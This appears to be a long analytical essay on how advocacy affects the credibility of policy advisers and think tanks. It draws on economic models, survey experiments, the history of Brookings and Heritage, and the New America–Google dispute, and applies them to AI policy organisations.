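The last row of the table shows what happens when the official can't tell which kind of adviser he has. If he thinks she is equally likely to be neutral or an advocate, her endorsement raises his confidence to 69%, just under his bar. Even if she is in fact neutral, sincere and right 80% of the time, he will do what he would have done without her advice. To persuade him, she must first convince him that she is at least about 55% likely to be neutral.

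Pielke warned that stealth advocates bring suspicion on people who never took a side, and in this example that suspicion is enough to make a neutral adviser useless. An open advocate doesn't cause this problem, because the official can apply the second row to her and the first row to everyone else. Hidden advocates succeed only while enough of the advisers who call themselves neutral really are. If 70% are, an endorsement from any of them gives the official 73% confidence, which is enough for the hidden advocates to get their bills backed. If half are advocates, an endorsement from any of them is no longer enough to win the official's support.

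An opponent of a bill can raise doubts about an adviser who supports it. Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon (2020), in *Merchants of doubt*, model an industry that does this to an NGO, a nonprofit that lobbies for regulation. The NGO knows whether a problem such as pollution is severe or mild. A "moderate" NGO lobbies only when the problem is severe, while a "radical" one always lobbies. Officials can't tell which kind they are dealing with, but they know the industry never wants regulation, so they ignore what the industry says about the problem.

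The company can instead pay for an investigation of the NGO and promise to publish the result. In the paper's example, an official initially sees a 10% chance that the NGO is radical. The company rigs the investigation so that it always returns a verdict of "radical" for a radical NGO, but also does so half the time for a moderate one. The official knows about the rigging and allows for it. A "radical" verdict still raises his estimate to 18%, while a "moderate" verdict lowers it to zero.

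A rise in the official's suspicion of the NGO from 10% to 18% can be enough to stop a law. Suppose he initially thinks the problem is equally likely to be severe or mild. At 10% suspicion, the NGO's lobbying makes him 91% sure that the problem is severe, and at 18% it makes him 85% sure. If he acts only when he is more than 90% sure, the investigation prevents regulation of the company. The company could also rig the investigation to raise his suspicion only to 11%, which is just enough to stop him, and then get the verdict it wants 90% of the time.

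The result depends on the effort of making policy. Legislators have little time and regulators must follow long procedures, so the official acts only when he is fairly sure that it is worthwhile. If making policy took no effort, a little extra doubt would lead him to write a slightly weaker rule, and Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon find that the investigation would never be worthwhile. When policymaking does take effort, the official benefits from the company's campaign because he spends less effort on legislation, but the public may not benefit.

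The company's other tactic is to found a think tank that contradicts the NGO. In the model, it prefers a think tank whose bias is unclear to the most respectable one it can get. In an example with 100 severe problems and 100 mild ones, the NGO lobbies on all the severe problems and, at 10% suspicion, on 10 of the mild ones. The think tank tells officials that all the mild problems are mild, and says the same about 90 of the severe ones. When the two groups contradict each other, the problem is severe in 90 cases out of 100, so the official's estimate stays at his bar for acting and he does nothing. The think tank has to concede that a few problems are severe for its denials to influence him, because if it called all 200 mild, he would learn nothing from it and his estimate would return to 91%, above the bar.

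Chiroleu-Assouline and Lyon suggest that a think tank can get this effect by hiring a mix of respected scholars and committed partisans. Hiring is also more believable than a promise to publish an investigation, since the company would be tempted to bury a verdict that cleared the NGO. According to the published article's abstract, a think tank cannot always achieve the same results as the investigation.

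The paper's real example of an attack on credibility is cruder than the attacks in its model. In 1996 Frederick Seitz, a physicist who had consulted for the tobacco industry, accused the climate scientist Ben Santer in the Wall Street Journal of altering a UN report to deceive policymakers. Santer had edited his chapter in response to reviewers' comments. Seitz did not promise to publish evidence in Santer's favour, so the model implies that officials should have ignored him. Such attacks may work because readers are less careful than the model's official, or they may fail. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) shows that a rational listener who distrusts the source of an attack can end up thinking better of its target.

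In AI policy, a company could use the same tactics against a safety group, such as questioning its funders. But officials can't assume that every AI company opposes every rule, since some company leaders warn of the dangers themselves. An attack from a company that usually supports regulation would therefore be harder to dismiss than one from the company in the model.

### Two advocates or one neutral investigator

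Opposing lobbyists can also leave an official better informed. In *Advocates*, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) compared two advocates with a single neutral investigator, focusing on the work of finding evidence. They assumed that evidence can be checked once found, and that the official bases advisers' rewards on his decision because he can't see how hard they worked.

Suppose an official is deciding whether to change an AI law, and there may be evidence for making it stricter, looser, or both. Searching for evidence on either side takes one unit of effort and succeeds half the time. If the official sees evidence on only one side, he changes the law in that direction. Otherwise, he leaves it alone. A neutral investigator earns six units if the law changes in either direction. She has a 50% chance of the reward whether she searches one side or both, because a second discovery would cancel the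 first. Since searching both sides takes twice the effort, she will search only one, however large the reward. If she can hide what she finds, she may search both sides, but then she has a reason to hide one of the discoveries if she finds evidence on both.

With two opposing advocates, one earns six units if the law becomes stricter and the other earns six if it becomes looser. Each wins when she finds evidence and her opponent doesn't, which happens a quarter of the time if both search. Searching is therefore worth an average of 1.5 units to each advocate and costs one, so both search. The official sees evidence from both sides, although neither advocate was trying to be fair. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, finds that people who already care about the outcome are also cheaper to hire for this work than impartial ones.

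The reward can be something other than money, such as credit for changing the law. A think tank that wants that credit has the neutral investigator's problem, because a report whose findings cancel out won't change the law. A salaried researcher doesn't have this problem if her boss can see how thoroughly she has searched, so the argument is weaker against a legislature's own research staff than against an outside group that counts its policy victories.

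The two advocates also need similar access to the evidence, but AI companies hold much of it. If a safety group can search only what companies publish, it may fail to find a danger because the relevant evidence is unpublished. An official who takes that failure as evidence of safety will side with the company too often.

### Reputation when nobody learns who was right

A track record should help an official tell advisers apart. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an official who doesn't know whether his adviser shares his aims and can learn about her only from what she does. An adviser becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Even an adviser with opposed aims therefore has a reason to be accurate for a while, until a decision is important enough that she would sacrifice her reputation to mislead him.

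The official in the earlier example could judge his adviser by her past advice. Suppose he first thinks she is equally likely to be neutral or an advocate. If she then opposes a bill, he should think it 71% likely that she is neutral, because neutral advisers oppose bills more often. If she endorses the next bill, he should be 73% confident that it is good, which is above his threshold. If her first advice was instead to endorse a bill that everyone later agreed was bad, the chance that she is neutral would fall from 50% to 25%. An advocate who cares about one bill can therefore gain credibility by first opposing another that matters less to her. A neutral adviser who understands this may be tempted to oppose a bill she thinks is good.

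An analyst who fears catastrophe may have less to gain from keeping her reputation. If she expects disaster within three years, being trusted in ten is worth little to her, and the current decision may seem the most important she will ever advise on. These are the conditions under which Sobel's adviser gives up her credibility to sway a decision. An official who knows what the analyst believes may therefore discount her advice, even if she would never exaggerate.

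The official must also find out whether past advice was correct. *A Theory of Advocates: Trading Advice for Influence* describes a planner who relies on a biased advocate for a series of decisions. After each decision the planner learns how accurate the advice was, so the advocate has less reason to distort advice.

Officials may never learn from experience which adviser is right about catastrophic AI risk. Suppose one analyst tells an official that the risk of catastrophe is 1% a year, another says it is zero, and the official thinks each is equally likely to be right. Even if the first analyst is right, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90%. After ten such years, the official should still think there is a 47% chance that the first analyst is right. If the state passed a safety law in the meantime, the first analyst can say that the law worked, and the second can say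 that it was unnecessary.

Officials can check smaller claims much sooner, such as what next year's models will be able to do or how much a reporting rule will cost companies. An analyst who is often right about these has shown that she understands the technology and the industry. But an advocate saving her credibility for one big decision would also take care to be right about them.

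## What experiments show about advocacy and credibility

In economists' models, officials work out exactly how far to discount a biased adviser, but real readers may discount her too much or too little. Researchers have tested how readers respond by putting different names on the same research, or by describing a scientist with and without a political cause. Many of the experiments asked members of the public about climate scientists, so the results may not hold for the civil servants, legislators and legislators' aides that AI policy analysts mainly write for.

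### How the public judges a scientist who recommends a policy

John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran the best-known of these experiments in the summer of 2014. As one of the team explains in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, they asked American adults to read a biography of Dave Wilson, a fictional climate scientist, and a single Facebook post by him. The post came in six versions. The mildest reported that atmospheric carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million, and the strongest recommended a specific policy, such as limiting emissions from coal power plants. The readers then rated Wilson's credibility. According to the magazine Eos, the ratings hardly differed between versions. Wilson lost a little credibility only when he recommended building more nuclear power plants.

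The coal post and the nuclear post both recommended a policy, so the researchers suspected that readers care less about whether a scientist takes a position than about which one. The 1,235 participants were a nationally representative sample, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. But a Facebook post is a mild kind of advocacy, and the experiment did not test op-eds, rallies or civil disobedience. The scientist Simon Donner, quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), welcomed the result but warned his colleagues not to treat it as a "green light" to say or do anything they liked.

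Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, tested whether scientists lose credibility by taking positions. In the study, 2,453 American adults read a statement by a scientist about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. The scientist either gave only information or added a controversial or uncontroversial recommendation. *Correction* (2019) replaced some incorrect figures in the original paper. In the corrected results, a controversial recommendation about flu lowered credibility by 0.38 on the study's measure, while an uncontroversial one raised it by 0.22. A controversial recommendation about severe weather raised credibility by 0.26, and one about climate change made no difference. The effects depended partly on the motives readers attributed to the scientist, especially whether they thought he wanted to serve the public or persuade it.

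An analyst who tells the public that AI developers should report serious accidents is therefore unlikely to lose much credibility, but she may lose more if she calls for a ban on training more powerful models. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which climate scientists gained credibility when they suggested education campaigns in op-eds, but not when they recommended regulations and mandates. Much of what AI policy analysts recommend is regulation. If readers trust climate scientists more than think tank employees, these analysts also start with less goodwill than Wilson did.

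### Why two experiments on protest disagree

Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, tested a stronger kind of advocacy. In October 2024 they showed 2,856 Americans a news article about a protest against offshore oil drilling. The protest was either a legal march or a blockade that ended in arrests. An environmental scientist called Alex Fraser joined the protest in some versions and only endorsed it in others, while the rest mentioned no scientist. Readers trusted environmental scientists in general equally in all three cases. The data were 38 times more likely if Fraser's involvement had no effect on that trust than if it had one.

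The evidence about Fraser's own credibility is much weaker. Readers of the third version had never heard of Fraser, so the researchers could compare only joining a protest with endorsing one. Even for that comparison, the data were less than twice as likely if joining made no difference as if it did. Readers might have trusted Fraser more if Fraser had neither joined nor endorsed the protest.

In their first experiment, Thürmer and colleagues had 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists, one who attended rallies and wrote to politicians and one who gave public lectures and interviews. On average, participants rated the activist's competence at 5.44 out of 7 and the other scientist's at 5.65. They also thought the activist was slightly more hypocritical, but agreed with both scientists about equally.

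The second experiment, with 636 participants, used a more extreme activist. Police had arrested this scientist for helping to block trains, while the other scientist taught classes and organised lectures. On a scale from 0 to 10, readers rated the credibility of the activist's findings at 6.7 and the teacher's at 8.2. They also trusted the activist's whole field slightly less, rating it 5.1 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for the teacher's field.

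The description of the arrested scientist came from an earlier experiment on college students, which found no loss of credibility. The students rated the protester 6.1, slightly lower than the new participants did. But the earlier experiment compared civil disobedience only with milder kinds of public engagement, so nobody rated a scientist who did neither. The different comparisons explain much of the disagreement, but not why trust in the whole field fell in one study and held steady in the other. That may have happened because Thürmer and colleagues showed everyone both scientists, which made the contrast obvious.

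The activist in the first experiment also wrote that she saw no strong divide between her research and her activism, while the other scientist called herself a neutral expert. Readers may have reacted to those statements as much as to the rallies. An AI policy analyst who writes to legislators about a bill, and keeps that work separate from her research, might lose even less credibility than the activist, who lost 0.2 points. She would probably lose more if police arrested her outside an AI company's office.

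An arrested scientist would lose the most credibility among the people she most needs to persuade. In the second experiment, participants who described themselves as activists rated the arrested scientist's findings 8.1 and the teacher's 8.9, while everyone else rated them 6.0 and 7.8. The gap was also larger among people who trusted science less and people further to the right.

### Endorsing a candidate

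Supporting a politician can damage credibility far more than supporting a policy. The journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president in October 2020. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested the effect on 4,260 Americans the following summer. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and half read about Nature's new visual design. Zhang then asked how well informed and how impartial they thought the journal was.

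Trump supporters already trusted Nature less than Biden supporters did. Among people who read about the endorsement, the gap was about twice as wide on impartiality and three and a half times as wide on knowledge, almost entirely because Trump supporters' ratings fell. Zhang also offered participants articles from a choice of sources about how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who hadn't read about the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with 23% of those who had. Trump supporters who read about the endorsement also trusted American scientists in general a little less. The endorsement barely changed anyone's opinion of Biden or Trump.

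Trump supporters who had thought it very unlikely that Nature would endorse anyone lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had done so. The official in the models reacts the same way when he discovers that an adviser he took for neutral is an advocate. The result also suggests that an open advocate has less to lose from each new statement than an institution with a reputation for neutrality.

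An analyst who backs an AI bill is recommending a policy, not endorsing a candidate, and most policy recommendations in Kotcher's experiment did not hurt credibility with readers. The risk grows if the bill becomes one party's cause, because the other party's supporters may then see her position as partisan loyalty. She may not be able to prevent that, since politicians decide which party takes up the bill.

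### When the public sees only an affiliation

Readers may also judge an expert by her employer before they know her opinions. Two experiments tested this on 2,546 Finnish adults in early 2025. The first described a policy report and attributed it at random to the government, university researchers or a think tank. On a scale from 0 to 100, readers rated the report about 8 points more likely to be true when it was attributed to university researchers than when it was attributed to the government. They thought a think tank's report about as likely to be true as the government's, but their support for changing government policy because of it was 7.5 points lower.

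The university's advantage in accuracy was 13 points for reports about inflation, 5 for climate change and 7 for immigration, the latter two being topics that divide Finns more. It was also about 8 points smaller when a report supported what the reader already believed. The second experiment used a proposal to ban demonstrations, which most participants disliked. Participants found the ban 4.5 points more acceptable when it came from university researchers than from the government, while a think tank's name made no difference.

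If Americans react the same way, an AI policy analyst benefits most from a university post when her conclusions are unwelcome, although the benefit shrinks once the subject has divided the public. But Finland may be unusual, because many of its think tanks have visible ties to political parties. Readers who can't place a think tank on the political spectrum may find it more credible, or its name may have no effect on them. Some readers resist experts of every kind. *Do Populists Listen to Expertise?* (2026), based on surveys of more than 7,500 people in five countries, associates populism with less willingness to accept expert advice.

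### Civil servants and the name on the report

In *Whom Do Bureaucrats Believe?*, Doberstein (2017) tested whether authors' names affect how credible civil servants find policy research. Staff of the provincial government of British Columbia read excerpts from research on the minimum wage and on income splitting, a tax rule that lets couples share their income, and rated the credibility of each. For half of the readers, Doberstein switched the authors' names at random and left the text unchanged.

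Doberstein describes the results in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. A report on raising the province's minimum wage by the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, received the lowest average rating of all the minimum-wage texts when it carried the institute's name. When Doberstein attributed the same report to University of Toronto academics, the odds of a higher rating almost quadrupled. When he attributed an article by Toronto economists to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%.

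These effects are very large. For a reader with an even chance of giving a report one of the better ratings, the first switch would raise that chance to almost 80% and the second would cut it to about 24%. Across all the texts, readers found academics the most credible, then think tanks, then advocacy groups that publish research, such as the Canadian Labour Congress.

*The Credibility Chasm in Policy Research* (2017) repeated the experiment in three more provincial governments and confirmed the result. Readers gave much lower ratings to sources they saw as more ideological. *Who Do Bureaucrats Believe?* (Doberstein 2016), a conference paper covering 701 policy analysts in four provinces, calls the difference a "credibility bonus" for academics and a "credibility penalty" for think tanks and advocacy groups.

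A civil servant who discounts the Fraser Institute may be acting fairly, because he learns little from a predictable source and can't check the data behind an excerpt. But he could read the argument, which was the same under either name. Doberstein thinks government staff are sensible to sort reports by source but probably go too far. They may also be too generous to academics, who have their own biases and sometimes leave inconvenient results unpublished.

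Of the readers in these experiments, Doberstein's most resemble the staff of a government AI office. But the experiment varied the name of an institution, not whether the author was campaigning for anything. A professor who campaigns for an AI bill might keep most of the extra credibility academics get, or might lose it once civil servants heard about the campaign. The Fraser Institute and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives are also well known, as are their politics, whereas a civil servant who has never heard of an AI policy institute must guess its politics from its website, staff or funders.

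It is also unclear whether the preference for outside academics holds everywhere. Guedes-Neto's *Bureaucratic Interest in Academic Evidence* reports an experiment in which nearly 9,000 officials in Peru, India and Tanzania were invited to learn about a website summarising the results of policy trials. Officials in Peru responded more often to American researchers than to local ones, but those in India and Tanzania did not. Officials were also less interested if the invitation mentioned that others in their ministry had already accepted.

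The content of a report matters too. According to The People Lab's *What policymakers want* (2026), policymakers were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend programmes with large effects, but they paid little attention to internal validity, meaning how well a study's design supports its claim about cause and effect. They also tended to assume that a study was sound if it reported a large effect. If people who work on AI policy make the same mistake, an analyst with an alarming number may seem more rigorous than a colleague with a modest one, even if the colleague did better work.

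### Elected officials and advice from the other side

Readers can rate advice highly without following it, so a better test is whether officials act on what they read. García-Hombrados, Jansen and colleagues (2024), in *Ideological Alignment and Evidence-Based Policy Adoption*, ran such a test on 5,678 Spanish municipalities. Earlier research had found that small improvements to a town's Wikipedia page, such as new photographs or a description of its festivals, increased overnight stays by 9%. The advice to make such improvements was cheap to follow and unrelated to left-right politics, and anyone could check online whether a town had followed it.

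The researchers emailed this advice to mayors and tourism councillors. The senders included the right-leaning FAES and the left-leaning Fundación Alternativas, probably Spain's two most influential think tanks. Some politicians received the advice from the think tank on their own side of politics and others from the one on the opposite side. Two more groups received links to identical articles in a right-leaning or a left-leaning newspaper. Another group received the advice from a professor at the London School of Economics, whom the researchers expected Spanish politicians to see as neutral, and a control group received nothing. The researchers also asked 84 academics to predict the results.

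| Who sent the advice | Academics' prediction | Towns that made a recommended change |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody** | 14% | 2.6% |
| **Think tank or newspaper on the other side** | 21% | 2.9% |
| **London School of Economics professor** | 28% | 3.5% |
| **Think tank or newspaper on the same side** | 34% | 4.2% |

The academics predicted the order correctly but greatly overestimated how many towns would act. Advice from the same side increased adoption by about 66%, but that was only 17 more towns in every thousand. Advice from the other side had almost no effect. The professor's result fell between the two, but the experiment was too small to show whether he was less effective than an ally or more effective than no one.

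Politicians clicked on links in the other side's advice about as often as on links in their own side's, although someone clicked on a link in only about one town in eight. The sender's politics seems to have mattered after they had opened the message.

A follow-up survey tested whether politicians believed what they read. The researchers told local politicians about a study in the journal Science that found that road signs showing the number of traffic deaths cause more accidents. Few of the politicians had expected this. Among the 951 in the analysis, those who heard about the study from a think tank on their own side were 18 percentage points more likely to believe it than those who heard from one on the other side. Those who heard from the London School of Economics were 21 points more likely to believe it, so a neutral source was at least as convincing as an ally.

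García-Hombrados and colleagues suggest that politicians need more than belief before they act, since advice from allies increased adoption nearly twice as much as advice from the professor. This may be true, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and changing a Wikipedia page is a different decision from removing a road sign. The finding about opponents is better supported, because their advice did worse in both experiments.

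A think tank that wants to reach legislators in both parties could therefore ask an organisation on each side to send out the same findings. This is harder to arrange for an AI bill than for tourism advice, because a bill creates winners and losers, and an organisation that dislikes it has no reason to help. Some AI policy groups also have no obvious place on the left or right, so a legislator may judge them by whether they share his view of the technology industry or by how much they worry about AI causing a catastrophe. The Spanish mayors did not have to judge FAES on such questions.

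American legislators also get advice from people who work for them or their allies. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes an experiment he ran in the legislature of an unnamed Southern state while working for a caucus, a group of legislators with a shared interest. He met with about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from a list of 16. He could then measure the effect of the information by comparing their positions on bills with and without a briefing. He had the caucus's backing in these meetings, which an outside AI group would first have to earn.

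### Emailing legislators about AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports an experiment about AI in which Schiff and Schiff worked with a leading AI think tank to email more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Some offices received a story, some expert information, and some only background on the think tank. The stories covered subjects such as competition with China and the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, caused by a facial recognition error. The researchers recorded whether anyone in each office clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar.

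The researchers report on The Living Library that legislators' offices that received a story were 30% more likely to engage than those that received only the background. Expert information worked about as well, which suggests that an honest broker can attract a legislator's attention without a dramatic story. The experiment measured attention, which an unknown think tank needs before anyone can judge its credibility. It can't show how much that credibility depends on advocacy, because every email came from the same organisation.

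Attention also doesn't guarantee support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire* that stories can reduce state legislators' support for early childcare policies. An aide who clicks on the story of Robert Williams shows some interest in facial recognition, but the legislator may still vote against the bill the think tank wants.

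## How advocacy think tanks changed policy research

The civil servants in Doberstein's experiment gave lower ratings to reports from think tanks whose politics they knew. Fifty years earlier, most American think tanks tried to avoid identifiable politics. According to McGann's *Academics to Ideologues*, the first ones appeared around 1900 as part of an effort to apply scholars' and managers' expertise to social and economic problems. The founders of the Brookings Institution, which dates from 1916, wanted it to be known as "scientific, impartial, and unprejudiced". The industrialists who funded the early think tanks were under political attack and disliked publicity, so they discouraged the think tanks from marketing their work (Rich 2005, *War of Ideas*).

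### Three kinds of think tank

The field's standard typology, which the political scientist Kent Weaver (1989) set out in *The Changing World of Think Tanks*, distinguishes universities without students, contract research organisations and advocacy tanks. ICAS (2016), a think tank that studies US-China relations, gives examples of each.

| Type | Example | Who sets the research agenda | Typical product |
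|---|---|---|---|
| **University without students** | Brookings Institution | Its own scholars | Books |
| **Contract research organisation** | RAND Corporation | Clients, mainly the US government | Commissioned studies |
| **Advocacy tank** | Heritage Foundation | The organisation's political principles | Short briefs |

Brookings scholars used to joke that they wrote their books for policymakers but only college students read them. RAND's studies were requested by clients, who could be expected to read them. James McGann, who spent decades cataloguing think tanks, notes in a 2016 Brookings book that he, Hartwig Pautz and Donald Abelson add a fourth type, the vanity think tank, which usually exists to promote a particular politician's ideas.

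Weaver warned that each model has its own tensions and that an organisation will find it hard to mix them.

### What Heritage did differently

Former Republican congressional staff founded Heritage in 1973. One of them recalled that Republicans already had a research group inside Congress and needed one outside it to promote ideas and do longer-term work that was still relevant to policy. Heritage declares in its mission statement that it promotes conservative policies, so in Pielke's terms it is an open issue advocate.

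Heritage hired people with political experience, while Brookings mostly hired people with strong academic credentials. Heritage also spent far more on getting noticed. Herb Berkowitz, who ran its communications, said that when a study came back from the printer the job was "only half done". Rich reports that Heritage devoted 20% of its $33 million budget, about $6.6 million, to public and government affairs in 2002. Brookings spent 3% of $39 million, about $1.2 million, on communications in 2004. The two categories don't match exactly, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap.

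Rich told Wiklund in *Financiers want to direct research* that Brookings relies on its research, while Heritage concentrates on briefs and ideological ammunition. Heritage also covered many subjects, so it could move staff from environmental regulation to Social Security when Congress shifted its attention. Liberal groups tended to work on one issue each, so they couldn't move staff this way.

Speed matters because officials often need an answer the same day. Issues in Science and Technology's *Washington's Media Maze* reports a survey that asked people in national policy where they would look for information they needed within two hours. Most chose news sites or an internet search, and only about 10% mentioned an academic expert. Given a couple of days, about 65% named think tanks and academic experts. Findings available only in a 400-page book are of little use on either deadline.

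Heritage's donors also had an argument for open ideology. James Piereson, who ran the conservative John M. Olin Foundation, told Rich that most of the supposedly disinterested experts of the mid-twentieth century were biased towards government action, so conservatives had to send their own experts to compete. Charles Lindblom made much the same complaint about neutral expertise but did not draw the conservative conclusion.

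These donors were not especially rich, but they were more willing than other foundations to pay an institute's general running costs. In 2002, twelve leading conservative foundations gave policy institutes about $29 million, while the country's fifteen largest foundations, none of them part of the conservative movement, gave $136 million. In 2000, the progressive Mott Foundation gave policy institutes slightly more in total than the conservative Bradley Foundation, but Bradley gave about eight times as much without tying it to a project. An institute with unrestricted money can switch subjects without asking a funder first.

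### What happened to the standing of experts

Many organisations copied Heritage. Rich (2004), in *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise*, found that the number of American think tanks grew from fewer than 70 in 1970 to more than 300 by the end of the century. He reached his 1996 figure of 306 by taking a directory of 1,212 organisations, removing university centres and groups that weren't independent or weren't trying to influence policy, and adding four that the directory had missed. His growth charts leave out think tanks that had closed before the 1990s, so they may exaggerate the rise. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Think Tanks and Policy Advice in the US*, which describes a book by McGann, gives a total of more than 1,500, but scholars count different things. Abelson told Gannett that the United States suits think tanks because Americans have a tradition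 of giving to nonprofits and the tax system encourages it.

More than half of the new think tanks had an identifiable ideology, and two-thirds of those were conservative. But think tanks with no identifiable ideology still spent the most in 1996, about $319 million, against $156 million for conservative ones and $48 million for liberal ones.

Advocacy think tanks changed how experts behaved. When Congress was due to renew the 1996 welfare law, Heritage, Brookings and two other think tanks each issued studies, briefs and press releases on welfare and marriage. In the first four months of 2002, the Washington Post mentioned the four think tanks twelve times in connection with welfare reform. It mentioned twice in total Harvard, Princeton, Berkeley and Wisconsin, which all had well-known welfare scholars.

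In 1997 congressional staff and journalists rated 27 think tanks. Heritage ranked first for influence and ninth for credibility, while Brookings ranked second for influence and first for credibility. The survey measured perceived influence, not whether Heritage changed any laws, but it suggests that an organisation can matter a great deal to people who don't fully trust it.

An earlier study, Rich's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress and the News Media* (2001), tracked 66 think tanks in congressional testimony and three national newspapers from 1991 to 1995. Congressional staff and journalists slightly favoured credible, non-ideological think tanks when they wanted guidance on an issue. They used ideological ones more when they wanted to build support, in staged hearings or on editorial pages.

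Rich also claims, more broadly, that ideological and aggressively marketed think tanks have damaged the credibility of experts in general among public officials. He draws on 135 interviews, the survey, and case studies of the debates over health care and telecommunications in the 1990s and tax cuts in 2001. This evidence better supports the narrower claim that officials discount ideological think tanks. His survey respondents could tell Brookings from Heritage, and still thought highly of Brookings. Congress was also becoming more polarised over the same period, and might have grown more suspicious of experts anyway. *Associations, Think Tanks Have a Leg Up in Advocacy Game* (Associations Now, 2019) describes a survey of 173 congressional staffers, who trusted federal watchdogs most but ranked think tanks and associations above other private-sector advocates.

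There is better evidence that research has split into camps. In *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026) traced citations among about two million policy documents from 1998 to 2021. Left-leaning think tanks cited one another roughly ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning think tanks cited their own side more than twice as often as they cited the left. The left has become more insular over time, while the right's citations of the left have risen slightly, so Heritage's imitators can't fully explain the split. House and Senate committees also tended to cite think tanks aligned with the party that controlled their chamber.

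In every policy area they examined, Kim and colleagues found that documents citing scientific research crossed ideological lines more often, especially if the research was influential. The reason may be that science gives opponents something to share, or only that less partisan authors cite more science.

The political scientist E. J. Fagan told the Niskanen Center that party-aligned think tanks act as "surrogate staff" for policymakers, and that some very important ones get about a thousand views on YouTube. LegBranch's *A polarized Congress relires more on party-aligned think tanks* shows that committees call more experts from these think tanks to testify on issues where the parties disagree more. In a 2011 essay for the Hudson Institute, Troy worried that newer advocacy think tanks would become part of an echo chamber and stop supplying new ideas. That would most hurt the legislators who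 share a think tank's views.

### Borrowed authority

Think tanks have a less obvious claim to be heard than universities, which can point to their degrees, or newspapers, which can point to their readers. Rich compares think tanks with AARP, the lobby for older Americans. AARP also publishes research, but legislators listen to it mainly because it has millions of members who vote, which think tanks do not have.

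The sociologist Thomas Medvetz argued in *Think Tanks in America* (2012) that think tanks borrow authority from academia, politics, business and the media. They hire people with doctorates, learn how Congress works, raise money and court journalists. They have to balance these activities, because relying entirely on scholarship would turn a think tank into a small university, and relying entirely on donors would turn it into a lobbying firm. Tchilingirian (2018), in *Producing Knowledge, Producing Credibility*, interviewed British think-tank researchers and found that they worked out this balance for each report. They sometimes aligned the interests of different professions and sometimes hid one profession's interests from another. Hiding those interests is risky, as New America learned in 2017.

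Baertl (2018), in *De-constructing credibility*, reviewed the literature and concluded that credibility comes from what an organisation is and does, how other people judge it, and the circumstances in which they judge it. Good research is necessary but not enough, so a think tank can lose credibility without publishing anything false, for example if a donor becomes controversial. On Think Tanks, which published the paper, adds that one organisation's lapses also damage the others, because people judge the sector as a whole.

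### New America and Google

New America opened in Washington in 1999 to promote ideas from what its founder called the "radical center". *Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018) describes how the organisation came to mix all of Weaver's models. It paid young writers to develop their own ideas, took millions of dollars in government contracts, and from 2012 housed a campaign to cut the federal deficit. A liberal donor on its board was so uncomfortable with the campaign's Republican funders that he left.

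Eric Schmidt, who chaired Google's parent company, was a founding board member of New America. He, his family foundation and Google had given it about $20 million. New America also employed Barry Lynn, who ran Open Markets, a programme that criticised monopolies, including Google.

In June 2016 Lynn was preparing a conference at which Senator Elizabeth Warren would criticise corporate concentration. Anne-Marie Slaughter, New America's chief executive, emailed him that the organisation was trying to expand its relationship with Google and told him to think about how he was "imperiling funding for others". A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion, and Lynn published a short statement praising the decision. The statement disappeared from New America's website and reappeared a few hours later. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave, and she dismissed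 him on the day the New York Times reported his account.

Lynn says that Schmidt complained to Slaughter about the statement and that she got rid of the programme because of it. In emails that The Intercept (2017) obtained, Lynn told Slaughter at the time that he had understood their conversation this way.

Slaughter replied that she was "absolutely not" acting on any response from Google. Writing for New America (2017), she blamed Lynn's repeated refusal to be open and collegial with his colleagues. In a longer defence quoted by Bruckner (2017), who works on think-tank transparency, she wrote that she took the statement down because it went up before she had finished reviewing it. She also wanted to warn Google that it was coming, which seemed to her a minimum courtesy to a funder. A Google spokesperson said that Schmidt had never threatened to withdraw funding over the statement and that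 the company's funding for 2017 had not changed (WSWS, 2017).

The emails don't establish why Slaughter dismissed Lynn. He may well have been a difficult colleague. A consultant hired by the board interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America and reported that staff did not generally blame funder pressure for his departure. But Slaughter's own words leave little doubt that she had Google's money in mind when she dealt with his work. A donor can influence a think tank without making a threat if the chief executive is already worrying about the next grant.

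The dispute also hurt other researchers. According to the Washington Examiner's *The Do-Not-Think Tank*, written by a fellow who resigned, 25 current and former fellows told the board that their individual credibility depended on freedom from donor influence. Bruckner thinks the damage would have been worse if New America had kept its donors' names secret. New America now publishes how much each donor gives and for what purpose. It did not adopt a policy on whether staff must warn donors about unwelcome work, although the dispute centred on that practice.

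Before publishing anything critical of a company that funds it, an AI policy institute could decide when donors get to see its reports. A rule that donors see them at the same time as everyone else would be easy to defend, but any rule would be harder to defend if the institute made it after a donor complained.

### What AI policy organisations can learn

Heritage's ratings suggest that an AI policy group can argue openly for a law and be useful without a reputation for neutrality, provided some legislators already want roughly what it wants and need arguments, witnesses and draft language. Its influence will then depend heavily on whether those legislators are in power. A group that hopes to persuade the undecided needs the kind of credibility that Brookings had.

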